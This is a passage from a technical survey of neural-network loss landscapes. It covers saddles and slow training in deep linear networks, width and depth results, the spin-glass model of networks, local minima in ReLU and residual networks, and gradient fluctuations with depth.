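At the origin, every product that contains a weight is zero. For L = 2, the last product in the third line contains no weights and equals 1, so the mixed derivative is −1 and the saddle is strict. For L ≥ 3, that product contains at least one weight, so the whole Hessian is zero. Along the line where all weights equal t, the loss near the origin is about ½ − t^L, so it gets flatter there with every added layer.

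Depth has a large effect on the gradient. If all weights start at 0.1, the derivative for each weight is (0.01 − 1)·0.1 = −0.099 with two layers and about −0.000000001 with ten. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights reach 0.9 after about 30 steps with two layers and about 125 million steps with ten. Large weights cause the opposite problem. If all weights start at 1.5, the derivative is about 1.9 with two layers and about 2,200 with ten, so at the same learning rate the first step would change each weight in the ten-layer network by about 220.

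Kawaguchi's theorem shows that, in general, a saddle is strict if the product of the middle matrices, W_{L−1}⋯W₂, has the full rank that the smallest hidden width allows. Degenerate saddles can therefore occur only where the product has lower rank. Random weights almost never give a lower rank, but a network initialized with small weights starts close to points where the rank is lower.

### Exponential time at width one

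Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that careful random initialisation does not solve the problem for a chain. The loss is a function f(P) of the product P of the weights, such as ½(P + 1)². Shamir assumes that f is smooth enough, strictly increasing for all P above −½, and minimised at some P below −½.

The first theorem concerns Xavier initialisation, a standard method that gives each weight in a chain mean zero and variance one. With probability at least 1 − e^(−cL), for some constant c > 0, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in L to get within a fixed distance of the minimum loss, even with learning rates exponentially large in L. Xavier initialisation keeps the average squared output constant at every depth, but rare, very large products account for most of that average. A single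 Gaussian weight has an average absolute value below 0.8, so the average for a product of 50 is below 0.8⁵⁰, about 0.00001. The gradient is similarly small, and Shamir shows that it stays small everywhere near the starting point.

The other theorem concerns weights that start close to 1. If the target is −1, the product starts out positive, so one weight must cross zero before the loss can get near its minimum. All the weights shrink together, and when they reach ¾ the product is only (¾)^L, so they change very slowly until one of them changes sign. If the target is positive and all weights start at 1, no weight has to change sign, and earlier work proves fast convergence. Shamir also proved that an exponential number of steps is enough in the slow cases, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

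Wider networks can sometimes avoid the flat region during training. Shamir trained products of two to eight 25 × 25 matrices to match minus the identity matrix, with 50 runs per setting and up to a billion steps per run. Training time grew exponentially with depth under Xavier initialisation and when the matrices started very close to the identity, but not when they started somewhat further from it. In experiments with other losses, exponential slowdown was not especially common.

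### How width removes the slowdown

Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that enough width removes the exponential slowdown under Xavier initialisation. Let r be the rank of the input data, κ the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of XᵀX, and k the number of outputs. Apart from logarithms and a factor for the size of the best linear solution, every hidden layer needs a width of order

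L·r·κ³·k.

With high probability, gradient descent then reaches a loss within ε of the minimum in about κ·log(1/ε) steps, as many as plain one-layer regression needs. Du and Hu make no assumptions about the data or the target. The required width grows nearly linearly with depth. Unlike the width required by m ≥ n, it does not keep growing with the number of examples, because r cannot exceed the input dimension.

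Width helps because a wide random matrix changes the lengths of vectors very little. A Gaussian layer of width m multiplies a vector's squared length by a random factor that varies by about √(2/m), and over L layers the variation grows to about √(2L/m), or about 14% for ten layers of 1,000 neurons. In a chain of width one, the variation is enormous and the typical product shrinks toward zero as depth grows. Du and Hu show that a matrix much like the neural tangent kernel, with one contribution summed from each layer, determines how the network's errors shrink, and that with enough width this matrix stays well conditioned throughout training. The sum grows with L, so the learning rate must scale as 1/L.

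Du and Hu conclude that wide layers are necessary for optimising deep models, which is a stronger claim than Shamir's lower bound and their own guarantee together support. The lower bound applies to width one and the guarantee to widths above L, and Du and Hu leave open whether their width is the smallest possible. Shamir also points out that noise, adaptive step sizes or other initialisations might avoid the slowdown without extra width.

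Results for other starting points and widths are more limited. For two layers, *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training* (2026) proves that gradient descent converges at a linear rate if the steps are small enough and the starting weights have a positive "support gap". For four layers, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Four-Layer Matrix Factorization under Random Initialization*, prove convergence in polynomial time, given conditions on the target and a penalty that keeps the layers balanced. They write that no such guarantee exists for general depth, presumably excluding very wide networks such as those Du and Hu study.

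### Depth as a preconditioner

Depth can also speed up training. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, worked out how the product of the layers moves when each layer follows gradient descent with very small steps. For a chain of L equal positive weights with product w and loss f(w), the result is

dw/dt = −L·w^(2−2/L)·f′(w).

With one layer, dw/dt is −f′(w), so depth multiplies the step size by L·w^(2−2/L). For two layers the factor is 2w, which is 0.02 at w = 0.01 and 20 at w = 10. Depth therefore slows movement near zero and speeds it up far from zero.

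The formula relies on equal weights staying equal. They do, because the square of every weight in the chain changes at the same rate, −2w·f′(w), so differences between the squares never change. For matrices, the corresponding condition is W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ, which is approximately true if the weights start near zero. Under this condition, a network with one output and overall weight vector W follows

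dW/dt = −‖W‖^(2−2/L)·(g + (L−1)g_W),

where g is the gradient of the one-layer loss and g_W is the part of g along the direction of W. Steps grow as W moves away from zero, and the part of the gradient along W counts L times. If W started near zero, its direction is roughly the direction of travel so far, so the second effect resembles momentum. Arora and colleagues call this a preconditioner, a transformation of the gradient before each step. They prove that for L > 2 no penalty added to the loss can reproduce it, provided the gradient of the one-layer loss is continuous and non-zero around W = 0.

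The widths of the hidden layers do not appear in the formula. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, networks with hidden layers of 1 and 100 neurons had similar training curves. This doesn't contradict Du and Hu's result, which uses random starting weights that are neither small nor balanced.

Whether the preconditioner helps depends on the loss. A regression with two examples, inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with targets 10 and 1, has the fourth-power loss ¼(w₁ − 10)⁴ + ¼(w₂ − 1)⁴. With one layer and learning rate η, each step multiplies an error Δ by 1 − ηΔ². The first error starts near −10, so η must stay below 0.02 or w₁ diverges. Under that limit, the error in w₂ shrinks by at most 2% per step, and more slowly as it gets smaller. With squared error, each step multiplies every error by 1 − η, so the same learning rate works for both weights.

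With two layers, the steps are small while w₁ is far from its target. Once w₁ is close to 10, the steps for w₂ are about ten times larger than with one layer at the same learning rate. But to keep w₁ from overshooting, the learning rate must be below about 0.0034, compared with 0.01 for one layer, so the steps for w₂ end up about three times larger.

Arora and colleagues found the same pattern in a regression task with 2,565 chemical-sensor examples and 128 features, choosing the best learning rate for each model. With squared error, two- and three-layer networks trained slightly more slowly than a one-layer model. With the fourth-power loss, the deeper networks trained much faster, and a three-layer network also trained faster than one-layer models using AdaGrad and AdaDelta, which adapt the step for each weight. But a one-layer model trained with Adam was considerably faster than the deep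 networks trained with plain gradient descent, and adding layers sped up Adam too.

With weights initialized near zero, adding more layers eventually slowed training. A four-layer network made visible progress only after about 65,000 steps, and an eight-layer network seemed stuck even after 100,000. When initialized near the identity matrix, both trained faster than a one-layer network. In a small convolutional network for MNIST, replacing each fully connected matrix with a product of two added about 15% more weights and sped up training considerably. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) presents such added linear layers as a practical technique for nonlinear networks. There is little evidence of a general speed-up, however, because the linear tests showed a gain with a rarely used loss but not with squared error.

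### Diagonal networks and corrupted data

A diagonal linear network multiplies each input by the product of its own L weights and sums the results. In *Blessing of Depth in Linear Regression* (2022), Ma and Fattahi used such networks to recover a true weight vector θ* with few non-zero entries from data in which some targets contain large errors. They trained with absolute error, which is less sensitive to outliers than squared error but is not differentiable at zero, so the theorems for differentiable losses do not apply.

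Ma and Fattahi prove that the problem is not benign. If the number of examples n is at most a tenth of the number of inputs d, then at any depth, with probability at least 1/16, some settings of the weights that compute θ* exactly are neither local nor global minima. The network can fit the corrupted targets too, and doing so gives a lower training loss than computing θ* does. Ma and Fattahi's definition of "benign" is stricter than the absence of spurious minima, because it also requires the true solutions to be the global minima.

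Depth helps near the true solution in which all layers are equal. If each weight moves by at most a small distance γ, then with high probability the loss can fall by at most about (d/√n)·γ^L. The theorem assumes that errors affect fewer than half the targets and that n, though small compared with d, is large enough for the sparsity of θ*. At this solution, an input that is irrelevant to the target has a zero weight in every layer, so the network can use it to fit noise only by moving L weights away from zero at once. For γ = 0.1, their product is at most 0.01 with two layers and 0.001 with three. The same flatness that slows training at the origin is useful here because it keeps irrelevant inputs out of the solution.

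Ma and Fattahi also prove that a simple gradient method starting from small weights gets close to this balanced solution. For L ≥ 3, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^(2−2/L) steps, so deeper networks take longer, and depth does not make the training loss easier to minimise here. Deeper networks also stay near the truth for longer before they may start to fit the noise, so stopping training at the right moment matters less. In an experiment with 500 inputs, 300 examples and 10% corrupted targets, a one-layer model fitted the noise, and a three-layer model recovered θ* more accurately but more slowly than a two-layer one.

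### Weight decay

Weight decay makes the landscape of deeper linear networks worse. For a chain of L weights with target y, the loss becomes (P − y)² + λΣwᵢ². The cheapest way to produce a given product P is with weights of equal size, whose squares add up to L|P|^(2/L). The best product therefore minimises

(P − y)² + λL|P|^(2/L).

For two layers the penalty is 2λ|P|, which is convex. For three or more it is infinitely steep at P = 0, which produces the local minimum at the origin described earlier. Kamber and Parhi calculate the penalty at which zero becomes the global minimum. For y = 1, in this notation, their formula gives these values:

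| Layers | λ at which the best product becomes zero | Best product just below that λ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | close to 0 |
| 3 | 0.397 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.101 | 0.889 |

As λ grows, the best product shrinks smoothly to zero with two layers, but with more layers it jumps to zero. In these deeper networks, gradient descent can fail at penalties much weaker than the one that causes the jump, because it has to escape from the minimum at the origin. If all ten weights in a ten-layer network start at 0.1, the penalty pulls them towards zero more strongly than the data pull them away for any λ above about 10⁻⁸. With two layers and the same starting weights, the threshold is 0.99.

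For matrices, Kamber and Parhi show that the best solution has the same singular vectors as the target, so each singular value obeys the one-dimensional formula. All global minima compute the same matrix, except for a set of targets of measure zero. Chen and colleagues' classification of critical points shows that, with three or more layers and for all but exceptional penalty strengths, each local minimum keeps some number of the target's largest singular values, slightly shrunk, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the target has five different singular values, all large compared with the penalty, and every layer has at least five neurons, then for each number from zero to five there are local minima that keep that many singular values. Only those that keep all five are global.

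The penalty also makes the global minima more alike. Without it, the two-weight example has solutions with very different curvature, such as (1, 1) and (4, ¼). With it, all weights in a chain have the same absolute value at a global minimum. Kamber and Parhi prove that, for all but two values of the target, the Hessian then has the same eigenvalues at every global minimum. As λ goes to zero, the largest eigenvalue approaches 2L|y|^(2−2/L). For y = 1, this limit is 4 with two layers and 20 with ten, so the largest learning rate at which gradient descent is stable near the solution falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

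## The spin-glass argument for depth

The theorems on linear networks give depth no credit for removing bad minima. Becker and colleagues made the most explicit claim that depth itself makes nonlinear networks easier to train. They compared networks with the same number of weights and different numbers of layers, and reported three effects of adding layers:

1. The loss has fewer critical points.
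2. The minima lie closer together.
3. There is less of a trade-off between low loss and wide basins.

These effects were derived for a spin-glass model of the network, so the argument depends on how well that model represents a real network.

### Turning a network into a spin glass

A spin glass is a model of a magnet whose atoms push and pull on one another with random strengths, so that no arrangement satisfies all of them at once. In the spherical version, the state is a list of Λ real numbers w₁, …, w_Λ whose mean square is 1, and the energy is

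E(w) = Λ^(−(L−1)/2) Σ X_{i₁…i_L} w_{i₁}⋯w_{i_L}.

The sum runs over every ordered choice of L indices, and each X is an independent standard Gaussian number.

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, connected this energy to the loss of a ReLU network with L layers of weights and one output. A ReLU neuron either passes its input on or blocks it, so the network's output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. A path contributes its input times the L weights along it if all its neurons are active, and otherwise nothing. Getting from this sum to the spin-glass energy takes six assumptions:

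1. Inputs are standard Gaussians, and every path has its own independent input. In a real network, all paths that start at the same input share its value.
2. Every path is active with the same probability, regardless of the inputs and weights.
3. The network has only Λ distinct weights, where Λ is the geometric mean of the sizes of the input layer and the hidden layers.
4. Every product of L distinct weights occurs equally often.
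5. The mean square of the weights is fixed.
6. The labels are random. For absolute error, they are also as large as the largest output the network can produce, so the error is always linear in the output. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf), an independent coin flip decides whether the maximum is zero.

The third assumption drastically reduces the number of parameters. A network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons has about ten million weights, but the model keeps only 1,000 numbers, or one for every 10,000 weights. Choromanska and colleagues cite evidence that up to 95% of a large network's weights are redundant, but that would still leave one in 20. They also trained a small network whose weights could take only three values, and its accuracy fell by less than 2.5%.

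### Where the minima lie

For large Λ, earlier theorems about spin glasses describe the model's landscape in detail. Choromanska and colleagues used them to show that nearly all local minima lie in a band of energies between −ΛE₀, the global minimum, and −ΛE_∞, where

E_∞ = 2√((L−1)/L).

Critical points above the band almost always have many downhill directions. Choromanska and colleagues conclude that descent in large networks passes these saddles and stops near the top of the band, and that reaching the global minimum would take exponentially long. They consider this harmless because the minima in the band are good enough and the global minimum often overfits.

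This is mainly an argument for size. Their formulas also imply that greater depth is unfavourable at a fixed, large Λ. With L = 2, the energy is a quadratic form, the two ends of the band coincide, and there are no spurious minima. With L = 3, E_∞ is 1.633 and E₀ is 1.657, so a run that stops at the top of the band achieves 98.6% of the possible drop below the average energy. With L = 10, they are 1.897 and 2.135, and the run achieves only 89%.

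### Counting the critical points

Becker and colleagues instead hold the number of weights fixed. Their count of critical points comes from algebra:

1. At a critical point on the sphere, the gradient of the energy points along w, so ∇E(w) = μw for some number μ. This gives Λ polynomial equations of degree L − 1.
2. Writing μ as ν^(L−2) gives every term the same degree. Bézout's theorem, which counts the solutions of polynomial equations, then yields (L−1)^Λ solutions.
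3. One of them is w = 0, which is not on the sphere. The others come in groups of L − 2 that differ only in ν.

The number of critical points, with w and −w counted as one, is therefore

C = ((L−1)^Λ − 1)/(L − 2).

If all layers have size Λ, the network has about LΛ² weights, so 400 weights give Λ = √(400/L). The table shows the resulting counts. Since Λ is not a whole number here, the formula only interpolates between networks that could exist.

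| Layers (L) | Λ | Count C | Real critical points, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.5 | 2,990 | 300 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 80,900 | 1,400 |
| 11 | 6.0 | 119,000 | 1,400 |
| 21 | 4.4 | 25,100 | 530 |
| 51 | 2.8 | 1,170 | 90 |

As layers are added, the count rises and then falls. With 400 weights, it peaks at eight layers and first drops below its three-layer value at 40. For larger networks the peak settles at about ten layers, and a network with a million weights needs about 155 layers to get below the three-layer count. A two-layer network has the smallest count of all these, because at L = 2 the formula reduces to Λ, which is 14 for 400 weights.

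The count eventually falls only because Λ shrinks. At a fixed Λ, which corresponds to fixed width, the count always grows with depth. For Λ = 10, it is 1,023 with three layers, 349,525 with five and about 1.1 billion with eleven.

It also depends on the assumption of shared weights. A real network with 51 layers and 400 weights has 400 numbers to adjust, whereas the model has about three. Each number in the model stands for about 35 weights at three layers and 143 at 51 layers, so the approximation gets cruder as the count falls. The theorems about the band also require a large Λ. In simulations by Choromanska and colleagues with Λ from 25 to 500, the smaller systems often ended in poor minima.

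### Solutions that no network can reach

Bézout's theorem counts complex solutions, but a network's weights are real. Cartwright and Sturmfels (2010), in *The Number of Eigenvalues of a Tensor*, proved the same formula for the eigenvectors of a tensor, an array of numbers with L indices, and stated that it counts solutions over the complex numbers. They give an example of a real tensor with no real eigenvectors. The spin glass always has some real solutions, because a continuous energy on a sphere has a minimum and a maximum, but many of its solutions can still be non-real.

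*How Many Eigenvalues of a Random Symmetric Tensor are Real?* (Breiding, 2017) derives the expected number of real solutions for Gaussian tensors like those in the spin glass. For Λ = 2, there are L solutions, of which √(3L − 2) are real on average. That is about 2.6 of 3 for three layers and 12.3 of 51 for 51 layers. The average is about 116 of 2,551 for Λ = 3 and L = 51, and about 1,180 of 111,111 for Λ = 6 and L = 11.

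When Λ is large, the expected number of real critical points is close to √(8Λ/π) times the square root of C. The last column of the table uses this approximation, which is up to about 20% too high at these sizes. Becker and colleagues' count is therefore far too large as a count of places where a real network could stop. But the number of real critical points follows the same pattern: it rises and then falls at a fixed number of weights, and grows with depth at a fixed Λ.

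### Fewer critical points, closer minima, wider basins

Even an exact count would be a poor measure of how hard training is, because most critical points are saddles that descent can leave. *Explorations on high dimensional landscapes* (2014) describes an energy level, the "floor", near which most critical points with few downhill directions lie. Escaping one of them leads to another at about the same level, so removing half of them would hardly change the final loss. A low count does not ensure fast training either, because descent can take exponentially long on the deep linear chains described earlier, which have no spurious minima.

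The second effect, that minima lie closer together, may also come partly from the smaller Λ. Two random directions in Λ dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√Λ, which is 0.29 at Λ = 11.5 and 0.60 at Λ = 2.8, so even unrelated points look more clustered on the smaller sphere.

The third effect concerns a trade-off in the spin glass between low energy and wide minima. At a critical point with energy Λu, the average curvature along the sphere is −Lu, so the lowest minima are also the narrowest. Becker and colleagues found that this trade-off becomes milder with depth at a fixed number of weights. They care about wide minima because many researchers associate them with low error on new examples, which is a separate matter from whether descent gets stuck.

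### Tests on real networks

Becker and colleagues checked their analysis on ten small benchmark datasets and reported that it agreed with the trained networks. They compared a shallower and a deeper network, and describe both as having 726 weights and 22 neurons per layer. In the earlier example with 726 weights, a network with two hidden layers has 22 neurons per layer, but one with six has 11. If the deeper network had six layers of 22, it had 2,662 weights, and the comparison did not hold the number of weights fixed.

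Even at equal size, such a test could not confirm that depth lowers the number of critical points. With 726 weights, the formula gives about 48,000 critical points for three weight layers and about 17 million for seven, so any advantage of the deeper network must have come from something other than a lower count.

In *Archetypal landscapes for deep neural networks*, Verpoort and Lee, the latter a co-author of the spin-glass paper, searched for minima directly. They used methods from chemistry that map the stable shapes of molecules and the barriers between them. The loss of a shallow network, or of one with plenty of data, formed a single funnel. Deep networks with little data had more minima, but these had similar losses and low barriers between them.

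In related searches by the same group, the networks had to predict which of four shapes a cluster of three atoms would settle into, given two of the distances between the atoms. Each network had about 70 weights and biases and trained on 1,000 examples with a small penalty on the squared weights.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per hidden layer | Weights and biases | Minima found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 74 | 122 |
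| 2 | 5 | 69 | 3,630 |
| 3 | 4 | 72 | 13,298 |

With only 100 examples, the searches found 65,591 minima for two hidden layers and 193,036 for three, and neither list was complete. The spin-glass formula's value for 72 weights also rises over this range, from 6 to 29 to 52, so the searches contradict the headline claim about depth more than they contradict the formula. However, these networks are tiny, and nobody can list the minima of a network of practical size.

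In their experiments on real networks, Choromanska and colleagues varied only width. They trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer at each of several widths, from 25 to 500 neurons, on shrunken MNIST images. The final losses varied less among the wider networks, as they did among larger spin glasses. But these were test losses, while the theory concerns training loss. A network with one hidden layer also corresponds to L = 2, where the spin glass has no spurious minima, so the variation among narrow networks must have another cause.

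### The assumptions and what later work kept

Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, called the assumptions behind the spin-glass link "possibly unrealistic" and asked whether some of them could be dropped. They conceded that paths in a real network share inputs. The assumption about activations is just as hard to defend, because whether a ReLU neuron is active depends on its input and its weights, and this dependence makes the network nonlinear.

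Kawaguchi pointed out that the target and the activation function both drop out of the final formula. The model's loss therefore doesn't depend on the labels, and is the same for an easy task as for a hard one. The model also describes the loss on a single example, so it omits n, the number of training examples, which had a large effect in the searches for minima.

Kawaguchi then dropped every assumption except random activations. Averaging the network's output over these activations before comparing it with the target gives a constant times the output of a deep linear network. His theorem on linear networks then applies, so there are no bad minima for depth to remove, and depth only adds degenerate saddles. The remaining assumption is still too strong, because the averaged network can compute only linear functions.

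Trained networks also differ from the spin glass in their curvature. At a minimum of the spin glass, the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues is a semicircle centred well above zero. Huang and Deng report that in trained networks a few eigenvalues are large and the rest cluster around zero.

Later work has relied on the mathematics more than on the claim about networks. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) removed the restriction to ReLU by using a different method of counting critical points, and reported both strengths and weaknesses of the spin-glass model. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent studies no longer try to derive a spin glass from a network. They use spin-glass-like functions to study gradient descent in many dimensions, in a setting where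 exact calculations are possible.

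## Depth in nonlinear networks: guarantees and obstacles

The spin-glass argument for depth replaces a network's activations with random switches. Guarantees are weaker for networks with real activations, where most theorems show only that a deep network's local minima are no worse than the best fit of a simpler model. Other theorems show that depth can make gradients erratic, which slows gradient descent without creating any local minima.

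### What each neuron subtracts from the loss

Kawaguchi, Huang and Kaelbling (2018), in *Effect of Depth and Width on Local Minima in Deep Learning*, found an exact formula for the loss at a local minimum. It applies to fully connected networks of any depth and width with ReLU, leaky ReLU or absolute-value activations. The loss is half the sum of squared errors. Let Y be the vector of all targets. At every local minimum where the loss is differentiable,

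F(θ) = ½‖Y‖² − Σ_l Σ_k ½‖P_{l,k}Y‖².

The sums run over the layers l and the neurons k in each layer, with the output layer counted as one neuron. The term ½‖Y‖² is the loss of a network that always outputs zero. Each P_{l,k} is a projection, so each neuron either lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

The formula follows from the geometry of least squares:

1. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on the training data with respect to its weights. The outputs are linear in the last layer's weights, so the output vector Ŷ is a combination of the columns of J.
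2. The gradient of the loss is Jᵀ(Ŷ − Y). It is zero at the minimum, so the error is perpendicular to every column of J.
3. Ŷ is therefore the projection of Y onto the space that these columns span, and the loss is ½‖Y‖² minus half the squared length of this projection.
4. Each neuron's incoming weights have their own columns in J. Going through the neurons in order, P_{l,k} projects onto the directions that neuron k of layer l adds to those already covered.

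For example, a network with one hidden neuron and no biases computes f(x) = v·max(0, wx). Suppose the training examples are (1, 1) and (2, 1). At a differentiable local minimum with w positive, both columns of J are multiples of (1, 2). The projection of Y = (1, 1) onto this direction is (0.6, 1.2), so the loss is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The hidden neuron accounts for the whole reduction of 0.9, and the output layer adds nothing further because its column points in the same direction. Points with w negative are also differentiable local minima, but there J is zero and the loss is 1. Adding more neurons or layers without biases never reduces the loss below 0.1, since for positive inputs such a network can compute only multiples of x.

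Kawaguchi and colleagues conclude that the quality of local minima "tends to improve" with depth and width. This is much weaker than a guarantee that local minima are global. A larger network has more terms in the sum, but any of them can be zero. The terms also depend on the weights at the particular minimum, so the formula does not show whether a deep network's minima have lower loss than a shallow one's. The proof uses only the fact that the gradient is zero, so the formula also holds at differentiable saddles, however high their loss. Kawaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that, without strong over-parameterisation, the formula cannot guarantee a low loss in advance.

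In one special case, the loss at local minima can be bounded in terms of the network's width. Suppose a network has d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons, and the inputs and targets are independent Gaussian noise. For fixed activation patterns that meet a technical condition, the loss at a differentiable local minimum is at most about (1 − dm/n)·½‖Y‖² when dm is far below the number of examples n, and zero when dm is far above it, where Y is the vector of targets. This is because a random vector with n entries has, on average, a share r/n of its squared length in any given r-dimensional subspace. There is no similar estimate for depth.

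The formula also omits minima at the kinks of the loss. These minima can matter even though the kinks have measure zero. For example, the only minimum of |θ| is at its kink.

A stronger result holds if part of the network acts linearly on the training data. Suppose every hidden layer has at least as many linearly acting neurons as the network has outputs, and these neurons send no signal to the other neurons in the next layer. Then every differentiable local minimum is at least as good as the best linear predictor on the inputs. Plain networks may or may not develop this structure during training, while residual networks have a similar linear path built in.

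### Residual networks

A residual unit adds its input to the output of its layers,

y = x + g(x).

The added x is called a skip connection. Because the unit passes x on unchanged when g is zero, a deeper residual network can compute anything a shallower one can. Practitioners use such units to train networks with hundreds of layers, but being able to represent a good solution does not guarantee that training will find it.

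Hardt and Ma proved in 2016 that squared error has no spurious minima for linear residual networks, in which each unit computes (I + W)x, according to *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?* (Shamir, 2018). Plain deep linear networks have none either. The advantage of skip connections is that they move the flat saddle at the origin to W = −I, far from the usual small starting weights. In the earlier chain of ten weights of 0.1, they turn the factors into 1.1 and raise the derivative of the product from 10⁻⁹ to 1.1⁹, or about 2.4. If every W shrinks all vectors, every I + W is invertible, and the gradient of a convex loss can be zero only at a global minimum. Skip connections do not remove the slow descent towards a target of −1 described earlier, because a chain that starts with weights near 1 is a residual chain with small weights.

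Shamir then studied a nonlinear network with one output,

f(x) = wᵀ(x + V g_θ(x)),

where g_θ can be a network of any depth and form, and V is a matrix with freely adjustable entries. He assumed a loss that is convex and twice differentiable in the output, plus mild smoothness conditions, and proved that no local minimum has a higher loss than the best linear predictor wᵀx.

Kawaguchi and Bengio (2018) prove more in *Depth with nonlinearity creates no bad local minima in ResNets*. For one output, their proof fixes θ and sets u = Vᵀw, so that f(x) = wᵀx + uᵀg_θ(x) and the loss is jointly convex in w and u.

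- If w is not zero, small changes to V can produce any small change in u. A local minimum is then a critical point of the convex problem and therefore its global minimum.
- If w is zero, the output is zero for every V, so changing V slightly gives another local minimum. The gradient with respect to w, which is the average of ℓ′·(x + V g_θ(x)), where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss on each example, must be zero at all of these points. This is possible only if the averages of ℓ′x and ℓ′g_θ(x) are both zero, which again makes the point a global minimum of the convex problem.

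The loss at a local minimum therefore equals the lowest loss that any linear combination of x and the features g_θ(x) can achieve. Kawaguchi and Bengio also prove this for several outputs, provided there are no more outputs than inputs or features.

How good such a minimum is depends on the features. Consider again the inputs (±1, ±1) with the product of the two coordinates as the target, for which the best linear predictor has a mean squared error of 1. With a frozen branch, one whose weights do not train, the theorem gives the error at every local minimum:

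| Output of the frozen branch | Mean squared error at every local minimum |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 0.5 |
| x₁x₂ | 0 |

In a trained branch, g_θ can learn useless features, and then the guarantee only ensures a loss no higher than linear regression's. Plain networks lack even this guarantee because, as Kawaguchi and Bengio point out, local minima where every ReLU neuron is inactive can be worse than the best linear predictor.

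The theorems also assume a simpler architecture than practical networks have. In convolutional networks, V is a convolution, so its entries cannot all vary independently. Practical networks chain many residual units. Applied to the last unit alone, the theorem compares the network with a linear predictor on the features entering that unit, and training may have made those features worse than the original inputs.

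### From good minima to good training

The absence of bad local minima does not ensure that descent gets below the linear predictor's loss. Shamir gives the example

F(w, v) = ½(w(1 + εv) − 1)²,

in which the residual branch multiplies its input by a small constant ε. The linear predictor w = 1 has zero loss. At w = 0, v = −1/ε, the loss is ½, the gradient is zero, and the curvatures are ε and −ε. This is a strict saddle, but for small ε the way down is almost flat. The saddle lies far from the origin, so it matters only if the weights grow large.

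A penalty would keep the weights small, but it can create spurious minima here too. With ε = 1, the loss (w(1 + v) − 1)² + ¼(w² + v²) has a local minimum of about 1.05 near (w, v) = (−1, −1.6) and a global minimum of about 0.15 near (0.66, 0.33).

Shamir obtained a guarantee for SGD itself by connecting the input directly to the output, f(x) = wᵀx + vᵀg_θ(x). The loss is convex in w and v for every θ. Training θ changes this convex problem from step to step, but a linear predictor, with v = 0, has the same loss throughout. A standard result on online learning then shows that, if w and v stay in a bounded region, at least one of the first T steps has a loss that exceeds that of the best linear predictor in the region by at most about a constant times 1/√T. The guarantee holds however the nonlinear branch g_θ changes, so it doesn't show that training the branch helps.

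Wang, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Skip Connection Provable to Reform the Neural Network Loss Landscape?*, use a two-layer network instead of a linear one as the standard of comparison. Their skip connection runs around a deep ReLU block placed after a first hidden layer of m neurons. The loss is convex in the output and includes a penalty on the weights. Let F* be the best penalised loss of a two-layer network with at most m^η neurons, for some η between 0 and 1. They prove that a path connects any two settings with loss at most λ, along which the loss never exceeds the larger of λ and F* by more than a constant times

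m^((η−1)/d),

where d is the number of inputs. Strict local minima worse than F* are therefore shallow if m is large enough.

The first stage of the path frees some neurons in the first layer. When m is large, many of that layer's weight vectors point in nearly the same direction, so one neuron can take over another's outgoing weights with little increase in the loss. The freed neurons then take on the weights of the best small two-layer network. Finally, the output weights shift to these neurons while the deep block's contribution fades to zero. Because the loss is convex in the output, it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends of this last stage.

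The bound shrinks so slowly that, with ten inputs and η = ½, halving it takes about a million times as many neurons. Only width lowers the barriers here. The skip connection keeps the deep block from raising them by more than this bound, but the theorem does not show that plain deep networks have higher barriers.

### Gradients that fluctuate

Random initial weights usually have variance 2/m in ReLU networks, where m is the width of the previous layer. This keeps the mean square of the gradient the same at every depth. Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, showed that the spread around this mean depends on one number, the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden widths,

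β = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m_{L−1}.

Let Z be the derivative of one output with respect to one input. In a network with d inputs, the mean of Z² is 1/d at any depth, but the mean of Z⁴ grows exponentially with β.

Hanin derives this by writing Z as a sum over all paths from the input to the output. For even powers of Z, each neuron on a path behaves on average as if a fair coin decided whether it was active. If the weights are Gaussian and the output layer has no activation, his formula gives

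E[Z⁴]/E[Z²]² = 3·(1 + 5/m₁)(1 + 5/m₂)⋯(1 + 5/m_{L−1}).

A Gaussian variable has a ratio of 3. The table compares the two 726-weight networks from earlier and two others with 1,000 hidden neurons each.

| Hidden layers | β | E[Z⁴]/E[Z²]² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 22 neurons | 0.09 | 4.5 |
| 6 of 11 neurons | 0.55 | 28 |
| 5 of 200 neurons | 0.025 | 3.4 |
| 50 of 20 neurons | 2.5 | about 210,000 |

In the last network, nearly all the derivatives are tiny and a few are enormous. Hanin proves that when β is large, derivatives vary this way both across random initialisations and within a single network. No single learning rate then suits all the weights.

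One narrow layer can raise β as much as many layers of moderate width. Two layers of 42 and 2 neurons have the same total number of neurons as two layers of 22, but their β is 0.52 instead of 0.09. For a given depth and number of neurons, equal widths minimize β. In an MNIST experiment that Hanin cites, networks with larger β needed more epochs to reach 20% accuracy.

His theorems cover ReLU networks with independent weights, at initialisation and for one input at a time. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) extended the analysis to a much larger class of activations. When all layers have similar widths, the ratio of depth to width controls the fluctuations, and a simplified version of the exploding and vanishing gradient problem occurs exactly when this ratio is large. Making a network deeper at fixed width therefore increases the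 fluctuations, but increasing the width in proportion to the depth prevents this.

### Gradients that resemble noise

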